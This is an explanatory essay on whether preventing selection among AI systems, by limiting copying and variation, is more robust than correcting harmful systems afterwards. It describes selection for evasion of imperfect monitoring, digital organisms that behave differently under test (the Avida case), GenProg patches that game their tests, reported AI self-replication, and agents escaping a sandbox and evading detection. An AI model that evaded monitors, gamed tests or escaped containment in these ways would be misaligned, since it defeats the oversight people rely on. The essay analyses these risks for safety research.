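# Preventing selection among AI systems by limiting copying and variation, compared with correcting harmful behaviour afterwards

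## What makes selection act on AI systems, and at which points can it be stopped?

Selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common in a population. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it does not require DNA or living matter. Scholars have since applied the idea to languages, tools and computer programs, and some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Developers copy AI systems, alter them and build new ones from old ones. If the versions that spread best also happen to deceive their users or resist shutdown, they could become common even if nobody wanted them.

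People can correct harmful systems after they arise or try to prevent selection from producing them. Correction means detecting harmful systems and removing them, retraining them or rolling them back to an earlier version. AI companies already do this when they retrain a model that misbehaved. Prevention means limiting how much systems are copied, how much they differ or how much of those differences their copies inherit, so that selection has little or nothing to act on. Whether prevention would be more robust than correction depends on what selection requires.

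### The three conditions

The standard account comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who named three conditions for selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ (variation). Some variants must survive and reproduce more than others (differences in reproduction). Offspring must inherit the traits that made their parents successful (heredity). *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), explains that Lewontin restated these conditions more abstractly in 1985, and that each is necessary for selection and the three together are sufficient. For AI, the population is the set of systems, or parts of systems, among which selection acts.

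In a hypothetical population of 100 running copies of a program, 90 are type A and 10 are type B. Each type's growth factor, R, is the average number of copies that one copy leaves per cycle, after all controls. Type A has an R of 1, so it replaces itself, while type B has an R of 1.5. After five cycles there are still 90 copies of A but 76 of B. After ten cycles there are 577 copies of B, or 86% of the population.

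Removing any one of the conditions stops selection. Without variation, all 100 copies are type A, and they still are ten cycles later. If both types have an R of 1, B stays at 10 copies in 100, apart from chance fluctuations. Without heredity, B still leaves more copies, but every new copy has a one in ten chance of being B, whatever its parent. The population grows to about 163 after ten cycles, and B still makes up a tenth of it because its advantage is not passed on.

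Selection also needs new variation to continue. Once nearly every copy is B, the change stops unless a copy of B appears with a further difference that also spreads. Most computer viruses don't get past this stage. Boudry and Friederich class them as replicators with no source of mutation, which can spread widely without getting better at spreading.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the three conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They ran populations of twenty agents, all copies of the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent faced the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. Under one market rule, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Under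 the other, errors cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. Bankrupt agents left the population, and the model created each replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors cost money, but fell from 37% to 10% when tokens did. The prompts that evolved when tokens cost money included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback, so the change cannot have come from agents working out a strategy for the market. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

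In a control version, the experimenters removed the differences in reproduction by deleting and copying agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that change was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. A population can therefore drift even without selection if copying is biased in one direction. But the collapse to 10% went against that bias, so selection is by far the best explanation for it.

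### What an AI system can pass on

Only text evolved in that experiment, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, never changed. In biology the unit of inheritance is mostly clear, but an AI system has several possible units, and different people copy each one.

| Unit | What passes to the copy | Who makes the copies today |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All the learned numbers, exactly | The developer, on servers it controls; for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the file |
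| Fine-tuned version (a model after further training on new examples) | The altered weights, or a small add-on file known as an adapter | Developers, their business customers, hobbyists |
| Instance with its memory | Notes and records stored while running | The operator's software, which starts and stops instances on demand |
| Prompt or agent template | Written instructions, lists of tools, settings | Users and companies, by hand or with optimisation programs they run |
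| Design | Methods, training data, lessons from the last model | The developer's own staff, and rivals who imitate them |

In every row, a person or software working for a person does the copying. These are all cases of replication, which means making another working copy, whoever makes it. Self-replication is the narrower case in which a system copies itself without a person authorising that copy.

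Selection requires variation, which in AI systems can come from copying errors or from changes that designers make deliberately. Boudry and Friederich complain that theories of AI evolution leave it unclear which of these will supply the mutations. For the systems in the table, deliberate change is surely the larger source, since computers copy files almost perfectly and people fine-tune models and rewrite prompts to get something different. A limit on variation would therefore have to restrict editing, and better copying would add little.

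AI developers can train what one model learned into the next, whereas animals do not pass on through their genes what they learned during life. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Companies also borrow techniques from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing weakens selection because it mixes lineages (a lineage is a system together with the copies and modified versions that descend from it). That seems right for selection between whole systems, but it applies much less when the borrowed piece is itself what spreads. For example, selection can act on a prompt that thousands of people paste into their own agents, even if those agents' lineages are mixed.

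### Where the four limits act

Four limits on AI systems each deny selection something different.

Central hosting means running a model only on servers its provider controls, so that users never hold the weights. The provider controls replication by deciding how many copies run, and outsiders can't make their own variants of the weights. A ban on self-replication also limits replication, but it covers only copies that a system makes of itself without authorisation and places no limit on copying by people.

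Freezing a model's weights so that they do not change while it is in use limits both variation and heredity, because an instance that cannot change its weights has no new weights to pass on. Slow updates leave all three of Lewontin's conditions in place but reduce the number of cycles in a given period. Type B in the invented population needs ten cycles to reach 86%, which takes ten weeks if cycles are weekly and ten years if they are yearly. The slower pace gives people more time to notice the change.

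Unlike any of these, correction aims directly at differences in reproduction. If inspectors find and remove copies of B often enough to lower its R from 1.5 to 0.8, its ten copies fall to about one after ten cycles. Correction is in this sense a form of selection in which people decide what to cull. One worry is that imperfect culling favours whatever evades it. Prevention and correction can also be used together, and Lewontin's conditions don't require a choice between them.

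### Where the worry came from

Samuel Butler was writing about machines that would overtake humanity by evolution in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. The current debate mostly goes back to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) rests on two premises. The first is that competition between companies and between militaries will let selection shape AI, whatever individual developers intend. The second is that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads the system at the expense of others, with or without a conscious motive.

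Hendrycks gives the example of a company that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, while a more careful rival tells its agent not to break the law. The first company's agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other firms will copy it. He adds that the number of generations matters more than elapsed time, and that AI generations could eventually pass in minutes. If he is right, how often AI systems are updated is itself a safety issue.

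Hendrycks had a population of competing agents in mind, but Remmelt Ellen, building on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argues in *Deconfusing AI and evolution* that selection would also act on a single, centrally run system. The argument concerns fully autonomous AI, which keeps itself going without humans. Its hardware wears out, so it must produce replacement parts. Those parts differ in their code and physical configurations, and these differences will lead some to be maintained and reproduced more than others. Ellen finds it unbelievable that none of the quadrillions of variants produced over time would have an advantage. A controller inside the system would have to spot and correct every variant that spreads in a harmful way, and Ellen holds that no controller could model the effects of all its own parts on the outside world. A second controller added to check the first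 would have the same limitation.

Readers of the essay objected that engineers already copy software with near-perfect fidelity, and that a controller with enough redundant copies of itself could stay unchanged indefinitely. Ellen grants that a flipped bit is easy to repair because there is a reference copy to compare it with, but argues that no such reference exists for the combined effects of constantly changing code on the world. This distinction is real and makes some selection inside such a machine plausible, but it doesn't show how fast the selection would go. Ellen puts human extinction at most hundreds of years after such a system arises, citing a long-run curve of energy use, but leaves the calculation of rates to others. One reader guessed that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. Without a rate, we can't tell whether correction would keep up. A machine that rebuilds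 its own hardware with no human help is also very different from the systems in the table above.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development, like dog breeding, meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they deny that much follows from this. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithful the copying is and whether change comes in small steps or in leaps. They care most about how far intelligent agents direct the process. When breeders decide which animals reproduce, the animals can become docile. Boudry and Friederich call AI under such control domesticated. AI that came to reproduce on its own, outside human supervision, would be feral, and they agree that this could be gravely dangerous.

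In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same distinction. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, no one controls copying, and the environment determines what spreads. The three researchers argue that selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

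Their evidence includes Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them. Harm of this kind does not require high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates vastly cleverer mammals. The institute also says that human control over AI reproduction needs to be central and complete.

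Control over reproduction can also be partial. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* mentions house cats, which live with people but mostly roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. By the breeder's test, they are only half domesticated. People may likewise have only partial control over how some AI systems reproduce.

### How close is uncontrolled evolution?

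Both camps regard an ecosystem scenario as dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version does something useful. Müller and colleagues think that such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the coding tests, and that performance on those tests largely determines which agents leave offspring. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. He says that AI has been totally domesticated throughout its history, and that companies respond to bad behaviour by training it out of the next release.

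Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with livestock is too comforting. Farmers selected for milk or grain, traits that didn't affect whether the farmer stayed in charge, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may be exactly the trait that erodes control. Boudry offers chess engines as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to switch off. This counters the claim that capability alone brings a drive to escape, but it is a weaker answer for agents that write code and operate other computers, because a chess engine has no means of escape for selection to improve.

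In July 2026, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry and a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting flaws in host computers. They concede that this copying "is not yet a consequence of evolution" but say that it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario. They add that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage.

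In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution also does harm, and he blames it for deaths from air pollution where fear of nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. Dog breeders also had only outward behaviour to go on. The two sides differ less in practice than their tone suggests, since Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild and has written that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or by malice.

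A reader of that essay pointed to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the reader's account, agents running on OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, moved their control infrastructure between public services and set up a swarm of short-lived environments to avoid detection. This is an alarming failure of containment, but the account describes no heredity, meaning no trait that differed between agents, passed to later copies and made those copies more common.

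Boudry's description fits the present facts better, and the reply in PNAS largely accepts it. His inference that human control makes these systems safe is weaker. Humans had about as much control as possible in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, where the researchers wrote the rules and their program made every copy, yet the token market still bred agents that gave wrong answers nine times out of ten. Boudry could fairly say that the fault lay in the pricing rule people chose and that no system had gone feral, but the harm to anyone relying on the answers would be the same.

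The two scenarios may also hold at once for different units. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers is a breeder of weights, while prompts, memories and agent templates pass through many hands with no one in charge of the whole. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess each deployment for five properties:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances autonomously
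- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass on
- whether it has ways to generate variants, such as fine-tuning or rewriting itself
- what selection pressures act on it, from benchmark scores to evasion
- what access it has to browsers, cloud computing, robots and the like

They would also ban some things outright, including agents that acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves unsupervised. Their letter gives no numerical threshold for when a breeder's stock becomes an ecosystem, so for now that has to be judged for each system.

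## When does finding and removing harmful systems afterwards fail?

The case against relying on correction rests on four claims:

- Some harmful variants spread faster than people can remove them.
- Removal that catches only some copies favours the copies that are hardest to catch.
- Tests judge behaviour, so they miss faults that are rare or that don't appear during a test.
- Those who do the correcting can't improve as fast as the systems they are trying to correct.

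Each claim faces a serious objection. For the first, much of the dispute comes down to arithmetic.

### How much removal is enough?

Suppose that each copy of a harmful variant leaves 1 + s copies per cycle when nobody interferes: the original plus, on average, s new ones. Inspectors then find and remove each copy with probability d, so a share 1 − d survives. The growth factor is

R = (1 + s)(1 − d)

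The variant dwindles when R is below 1, which happens when

d > s/(1 + s)

If s is 0.25, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Inspectors who remove 30% of the copies per cycle bring R down to 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875, and a population of 1,000 copies shrinks to about one in 52 cycles. Imperfect detection alone therefore doesn't make correction fail. The inspectors miss 70% of the copies in each cycle, but a copy that gets through one inspection faces another in the next.

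Now suppose one copy has a descendant that copies itself just as fast, but inspectors catch it and its copies only half as often. With d at 0.15, R is 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.0625. If each copy has a one in four chance of making one new copy per cycle, about two in three such lineages still die out by chance. Once established, a lineage grows from one copy to 1,000 in about 114 cycles.

The faster a variant copies, the more of it inspectors have to remove:

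| Copies left per cycle before removal (1 + s) | Share that inspectors must remove per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | more than 20% |
| 1.5 | more than 33% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 10 | more than 90% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

Computers can copy a small file in well under a second, so a self-replicating program could well belong near the bottom of the table. More frequent inspection helps a great deal, because s is the number of copies made between inspections. A program that doubles every hour turns one copy into about 16.8 million in a day. Daily inspectors would have to remove all but one in 16.8 million, while hourly inspectors would have to remove only a little over half.

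The objection to the first claim is that today's AI systems mostly don't set their own rate of copying. A company that runs its own model decides how many copies exist, and if it finds a fault it can withdraw nearly all of them at once. The claim is most plausible for systems whose copying nobody controls. It is also somewhat plausible where people keep copying a harmful variant because they profit from it. In the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues set up, the most profitable agents gave short, wrong answers.

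### Selection for evasion

The second claim comes from the evolutionary biologists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In a passage that Boudry quotes from their April paper, they argue that imperfect containment of something that evolves undermines itself, because it selects most strongly for the traits that get around the containment. They compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria but spare any that happen to be resistant. The survivors pass on their resistance, and their descendants take over the space the others left, so resistance can spread even if the drug doesn't cause the mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes the same comparison with pests and pesticides.

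The early results of such a campaign can be misleading, as the example above shows. Suppose the population starts with 1,000 copies of the original variant and one copy of its harder-to-detect descendant, and the descendant's lineage doesn't die out early by chance. After 36 cycles, only about 17 copies remain, and inspectors would seem to have cut the population by 98%. But roughly half of those 17 belong to the harder-to-detect lineage. The total reaches its minimum of about 16 copies a few cycles later and then starts to rise.

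Selection for evasion requires that variants differ in how detectable they are, that their copies inherit these differences, and that a sufficiently evasive variant appears before the population dies out. Whether one appears in time depends on what share of copies the inspectors remove each cycle. If they remove 30%, the original 1,000 copies and their successors have about 8,000 chances, one per copy per cycle, to produce an evasive descendant before they are gone. At an invented rate of one in a thousand, they would produce about eight such descendants, and it would be surprising if none became established.

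If the inspectors remove 60% instead, the number of chances falls to about 2,000. A descendant they catch half as often is still caught 30% of the time, so it dwindles too. Evasion would have to improve by more than a factor of three, in one leap or several quick steps, before anything could spread. Control that is less than 100% efficient does select for evasion, as the original argument holds, but it doesn't necessarily fail. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, largely by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them. But as Boudry points out, smallpox is the only infectious disease that people have eradicated after centuries of effort (rinderpest, a cattle disease, is a second if animal diseases count).

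Engineered bacteria offer a closer comparison, because people designed the controls in advance. Researchers have built microbes that die outside their intended surroundings or without a nutrient that people supply. *From domination to partnership*, a paper on using lab-trained microbes to clean up pollution, puts the escape rate of the best laboratory-tested containment circuit at around one in 100 billion. A litre of dense bacterial culture can hold a trillion cells, so several would escape even that circuit. Yet in the few large field releases, none of the engineered populations spread out of control. They declined quickly or were absorbed into the local microbial community. The paper attributes such outcomes to competition from wild microbes. In the terms used here, the bacteria had a low s, and escape didn't matter much because the escapees spread poorly. Nobody knows whether AI systems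 outside human control would also spread poorly.

Boudry accepts the evasion argument for AI that has gone feral. He thinks such systems would probably be very hard to eliminate, since each attempt would favour the ones that were harder to destroy. But he objects that today's systems don't meet the conditions for this kind of selection. For deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass their deceptiveness on to their copies. He sees no sign of this, and he thinks language models that behave deceptively in experiments are mostly continuing the kind of story the experimenter started. Even if he is wrong about the cause, he is right that an example of deception does not by itself show selection for deception.

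Rana and Singh consider it necessary to test models for deception, but add that deception has larger consequences if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and undergo selection across many deployments. Selection can't act on a deceptive answer that disappears when the conversation ends, but it can act on a prompt or memory that produces such answers and that operators copy because it gets results.

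### What tests of behaviour miss

Inspectors can remove only the systems they recognise as harmful, and Müller and colleagues warn that tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the public then uses the model ten million times a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million test runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble real use.

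This problem doesn't depend on selection. A test can miss a rare fault even if the fault doesn't help the system spread, in which case it stays rare. The usual answer is to keep correcting the model after release, by learning from the first failures in use and retraining it. Companies do this routinely, and it works well enough for most faults. But retraining comes too late if a fault does irreversible damage the first time it appears, the case that worries Müller and colleagues.

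More testing does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows this in a mathematical model. Members of a lineage choose between two actions, each of which succeeds in only one of two states of the environment. If the first state occurs with probability p, the lineage grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose the matching action. When a fraction f choose it instead, the lineage loses growth each generation equal to

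p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose, for illustration, that the first state occurs 70% of the time, but the evaluator scores new variants as if it occurred 50% of the time. The lineage settles at f = 0.5 and loses about 0.082 per generation on this logarithmic scale, so its growth factor each generation is about 8% lower than it could have been. Its scores rise as it moves toward this wrong value, and it gets there sooner if each agent tries more variants per generation. In the model, selection on actual results can eventually correct the error, but this may take a long time. Developers who rely on correction therefore need some evidence about outcomes that doesn't come from the evaluator they used in training.

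*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes many first-hand accounts of this problem from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Several concern GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving patches and keeping those that pass the most tests. In one experiment, researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as being in order. In another experiment, one candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers. Because of how the test was written, every candidate then received a perfect score.

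According to Lehman and colleagues, correction eventually worked in all the GenProg cases, with researchers obtaining properly repaired programs by improving the tests or forbidding certain behaviour. But the stories also show that experts failed to foresee some very simple ways of passing a test without doing the task. We can't use them to estimate how often tests fail, because the collection's editors chose 32 surprising stories from 90 submissions.

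### The Avida case

One of the stories shows selection for evasion from start to finish. It comes from Charles Ofria, a co-creator of Avida, a software platform in which small programs called digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete. The organisms could perform certain tasks to make their code run faster, and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates, but improvements in copying speed were interfering.

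He therefore tried to remove them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Under this rule, copying rates should never have risen. They stayed constant at first, then began to climb. Ofria eventually noticed that he was testing the organisms with the same inputs every time. Some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They seemed not to replicate in the test, but in the main population they replicated faster than their parents.

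Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms that now spread performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then copy itself faster in the main population.

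The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so it did not test exact copies of a mutant that had already passed. This probably helps to explain why the second version failed. A 50% chance of removal would have been more than enough to hold down a slightly faster variant if the system had repeated the test every cycle. The formula for R assumes such repeated inspection, and a single test when a mutant first appears is much weaker. The method that finally worked tracked copying rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

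The case is good evidence that evasion requires no intelligence. These tiny programs had no concept of a test, but they came to behave differently in one because the system deleted those that didn't. The case also suggests a weakness in how developers often test a version of an AI model thoroughly before release and then run many copies of it. Monitoring after release is closer to Ofria's final method.

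Ofria's Avida experiment is much weaker evidence about how trained models will behave. Avida organisms copied themselves with random mutations, and the system screened every mutant over many generations. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights against scored examples, and chooses between relatively few finished versions, so selection between versions has far fewer variants to act on. Training itself could produce similar results, because it rewards an honest model and one that hides its faults equally if both get the same score. But that is a different mechanism, which Ofria's experiment didn't test.

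Ofria's task was also easier in that he was looking for a single trait, copying speed, that he could measure exactly, while developers have no such measure of harmfulness. Rana and Singh propose that developers keep records tracing the lineage of system prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters and merged models. An inspector with those records could see which variants were spreading and where they came from, but would still have to work out which were dangerous.

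### From bit errors to effects on the world

Ofria could repair his test because he stood outside the system and understood what had gone wrong. Landry and Ellen argue that nobody, including the AI itself, could keep making such repairs for a fully autonomous AI that learns and rebuilds its own parts. Their argument starts from error correction, which engineers use to protect stored data.

For individual bits, those methods are superb. Suppose a computer stores each bit three times and goes by the majority. If each stored copy has a one in a million chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 quadrillion. Landry and Ellen deny that this success extends to what programs do. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

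1. Correcting errors at one level of a system says little about the level above. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that nobody has altered a program, but it can't show that the program is harmless.
2. Monitoring takes code, a piece of code can have more effects than a monitor of the same size could track, and every added monitor has effects of its own.
3. Detection takes time, and a small effect can grow through feedback before the controller responds.
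4. Some of the effects that escape correction will help to maintain or copy the parts that caused them. Since the controller removes the harmful variants that it can detect, those that it can't detect gain influence.

The last step applies the evasion argument to the parts of a single machine. To conclude that humans would go extinct, Landry and Ellen need a further premise. They hold that making and running hardware favours conditions such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and that these conditions would eventually spread across the planet.

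The best reply is still that machines can copy software almost perfectly. According to information theory, coding can make copying errors as rare as anyone likes, and redundant copies could check one another and switch off any that differed. Ellen answers that Claude Shannon's mathematical guarantee applies to a single communication channel, whereas a physical machine interacts with its surroundings in countless ways. Ellen adds that a learning machine changes its own code anyway.

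The point about learning is the stronger of the two. Coding prevents accidental changes, but a learning system is meant to change, and a perfect copying process will preserve harmful changes along with useful ones. So the reply works for a machine whose software stays fixed, but does little about selection in one that keeps rewriting itself. For the second kind, critics suggest something like an immune system, a part of the AI that monitors the rest for runaway replication. Bodies control cancer this way, though imperfectly. However, cancer in one person doesn't spread to others, whereas if a single AI ran the whole world, there would be no others left unaffected. One critic also conceded that the immune system would have to work every time, since runaway replication would need to succeed only once.

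That overstates the difficulty, because systems that escape removal once can still be removed later. In the earlier example, the harder-to-detect lineage took 114 cycles to reach 1,000 copies. Raising the detection rate above 20% at any point during those cycles would have made the lineage shrink.

The same arithmetic shows a gap in Landry and Ellen's argument. They give good reasons to think that no controller could predict all the effects of a complex system's parts, but nobody has demonstrated their next step, that some harmful variants will therefore spread whatever the controller does. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without a model of the weather, and a controller could likewise succeed without predicting everything if it removed each spreading variant at a rate above s/(1 + s). To show that the controller must fail, they would need to show that the detection rate for at least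 one variant has to fall below that threshold and stay there. Ellen says that Landry reasoned in formal notation but doesn't claim to have a mathematical proof.

### Can correction keep up?

So far, d has been treated as fixed unless the variant changes, but people also improve their detection methods. Boudry bases much of his case for correction on this. He thinks deception currently makes a model less likely to have successors, because developers train it out of later releases. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models score better on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) and argues that competition has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

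Retraining makes many kinds of bad behaviour less common. Rising scores on behavioural tests are weaker evidence, because a model that had learned to behave well only when tested would also score higher. In their April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that models already show deceptive competence, and that hidden triggers (inputs that set off unwanted behaviour) persist under ordinary safety measures. Boudry complains that they give no reference for this. Evidence from real use, gathered in situations that the models can't distinguish from any other, would help to settle the matter.

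Boudry's longest-running evidence comes from computer viruses and worms. In a discussion of his essay, he calls them a natural experiment in self-propagating software. They have circulated since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and some change their own code to avoid recognition. A new virus may spread quickly at first, but defenders identify it and update their software long before it reaches every computer. Defenders have kept the internet working without ever eradicating malware.

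Defence against malware is a success for correction, and it shows that defenders can tolerate a permanent population of harmful programs. It works partly because copies of a virus are so alike. Once an analyst has identified one copy, antivirus companies can send its description to millions of machines, which makes every similar copy much easier to detect. Viruses that alter their own code are harder to catch, but the alterations mostly disguise the same program. Nearly all the real improvements come from programmers writing new versions. Malware has therefore been a demanding test of defences against human ingenuity, but not against programs that find new ways into computers by themselves and pass on what they learn.

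Speed matters at least as much. If the cycles in the earlier example last a week, the harder-to-detect lineage takes more than two years to reach 1,000 copies, and defenders have plenty of time to study it. If they last a minute, as Hendrycks thinks AI generations eventually might, the lineage gets there in less than two hours. Defenders can automate their work too, and Boudry expects them to use well-behaved AI to hunt down AI that misbehaves. Whether that would be enough depends on which side's AI is better and how quickly defenders notice a new lineage spreading.

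Boudry thinks a lasting arms race is much more likely than a defeat. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey, so feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond. He acknowledges one exception, that early humans wiped out several species of large animals, but he considers that a contest between one uniquely intelligent species and a number of slow-witted ones, whereas feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI. His argument is reasonable, but it relies on the domesticated systems staying capable and loyal, which their developers would check by testing their behaviour.

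## Does limiting copying and variation escape the same failure?

Prevention is clearly better than correction at reducing the number of harmful variants that arise. Its advantage in stopping their spread is smaller, because some copying will evade the limits, much as some harmful behaviour goes undetected by inspections.

### Cutting the supply

The average number of harmful variants that appear per cycle is the number of new copies multiplied by the chance of a harmful change in each. A million copies, each with a one in a million chance, yield one harmful variant per cycle on average. If developers cut both numbers a hundredfold, to 10,000 copies and a one in 100 million chance, the average falls to one harmful variant per 10,000 cycles.

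Correction doesn't reduce the supply of harmful variants in this way. Inspectors remove only the harmful copies, and the ordinary copies keep producing new harmful variants at the same rate.

The multiplication is more reliable for accidental changes than for deliberate ones, which are probably the larger source of variation in AI systems. Suppose 1,000 developers can modify a model and ten of them want to strip out its safeguards. A rule that deters only the other 990 reduces the number of people making changes by 99% but doesn't reduce the supply of unsafe versions.

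### A leaky limit has a threshold too

Suppose that each copy of a variant runs for one cycle, attempts to make r further copies and then stops. A limit blocks each attempt with probability b. The growth factor is

R = r(1 − b)

and the variant dwindles when

b > 1 − 1/r

A limit must block more than half of copying attempts if r is 2 and more than 90% if r is 10, the same percentages as for inspectors. By this formula, blocking a copy before it runs has the same effect as deleting it immediately afterwards.

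Imperfect limits on copying also select for evasion. If r is 2 and the limit blocks 60% of attempts, R is 0.8. A descendant that the limit blocks only half as often has an R of 1.4 and spreads. The warning that imperfect containment favours whatever gets around it therefore applies to bans and access controls as much as to inspections.

The formula also holds only if every copy stops after one cycle. If copies keep running, a limit that blocks 90% of attempts only slows the growth. With r at 2, the population still grows by 20% per cycle. A limit on copying therefore works only if copies expire, for example because operators shut down every instance after a set time, or if someone deletes them, which is a form of correction.

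### Lineages that change before they die out

What remains of prevention's advantage is mostly a matter of numbers. When R is below 1, one copy leaves R copies on average, which leave R² copies, and so on. The whole lineage, counting the first copy, averages

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

This comes to 2 copies at an R of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Each new copy is another chance for a change that raises R above 1.

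In the earlier example, inspectors held R to 0.875 but started when there were already 1,000 copies, so the variant had about 8,000 chances to produce an evasive descendant. A limit that held R to the same value from the first copy would allow about eight chances. Inspectors could match that by starting at the first copy, but they usually learn that a new variant is harmful only after it has spread.

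However, even a small lineage can escape. In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003) calculated how often pathogens do this. They modelled animal pathogens that start with each infected person infecting fewer than one other on average, which is conventionally considered too few to start a human epidemic. In the model, a pathogen repeatedly crosses from animals to people. Each infected person infects a random number of others, with an average of R, and each new infection has a small chance, µ, of carrying a mutant with an R above 1. Every chain of infection would die out without mutation, but a few chains produce the mutant before that happens.

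The table applies their assumptions to an invented µ of one in a thousand.

| R of the original | Average size of the lineage | Chance that the lineage produces a variant with R above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.5% |

The last figure is well below the 10% one might expect from an average of 100 copies, because most lineages stop after a few copies, while a few run to thousands and produce several such variants.

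Antia and colleagues found that the probability of an epidemic depends most strongly on the R of the original pathogen. This probability rises roughly in proportion to µ and depends only modestly on how well the mutant spreads. If the pathogen needs several mutations and the early ones bring no advantage, the probability is roughly proportional to µ raised to the number of mutations. Halving µ then cuts the risk of an escape that needs two mutations to about a quarter. Escape is more likely if the early mutations help the pathogen spread.

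A limit can therefore lose much of its value without visibly failing. If R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, every ordinary leak still dies out, but the chance that a leak turns into something worse is almost nine times higher. The risk also grows with the number of leaks. At an R of 0.9, a thousand separate leaks would produce eight or nine escapes on average.

Antia and colleagues gave the example of monkeypox, which spread poorly between people. Smallpox vaccination gives about 85% protection against it, so they expected its R to rise as immunity faded after vaccination ended. They expected R to stay below 1, but with a markedly higher chance of adaptation. The virus did spread between people around the world in 2022, though dense networks of sexual contact may explain this just as well as evolution does. Oral polio vaccine, which contains live virus, is closer to a deliberate limit on copying. *A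 general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* notes that such vaccines are designed to have an R below 1 but can evolve to spread better.

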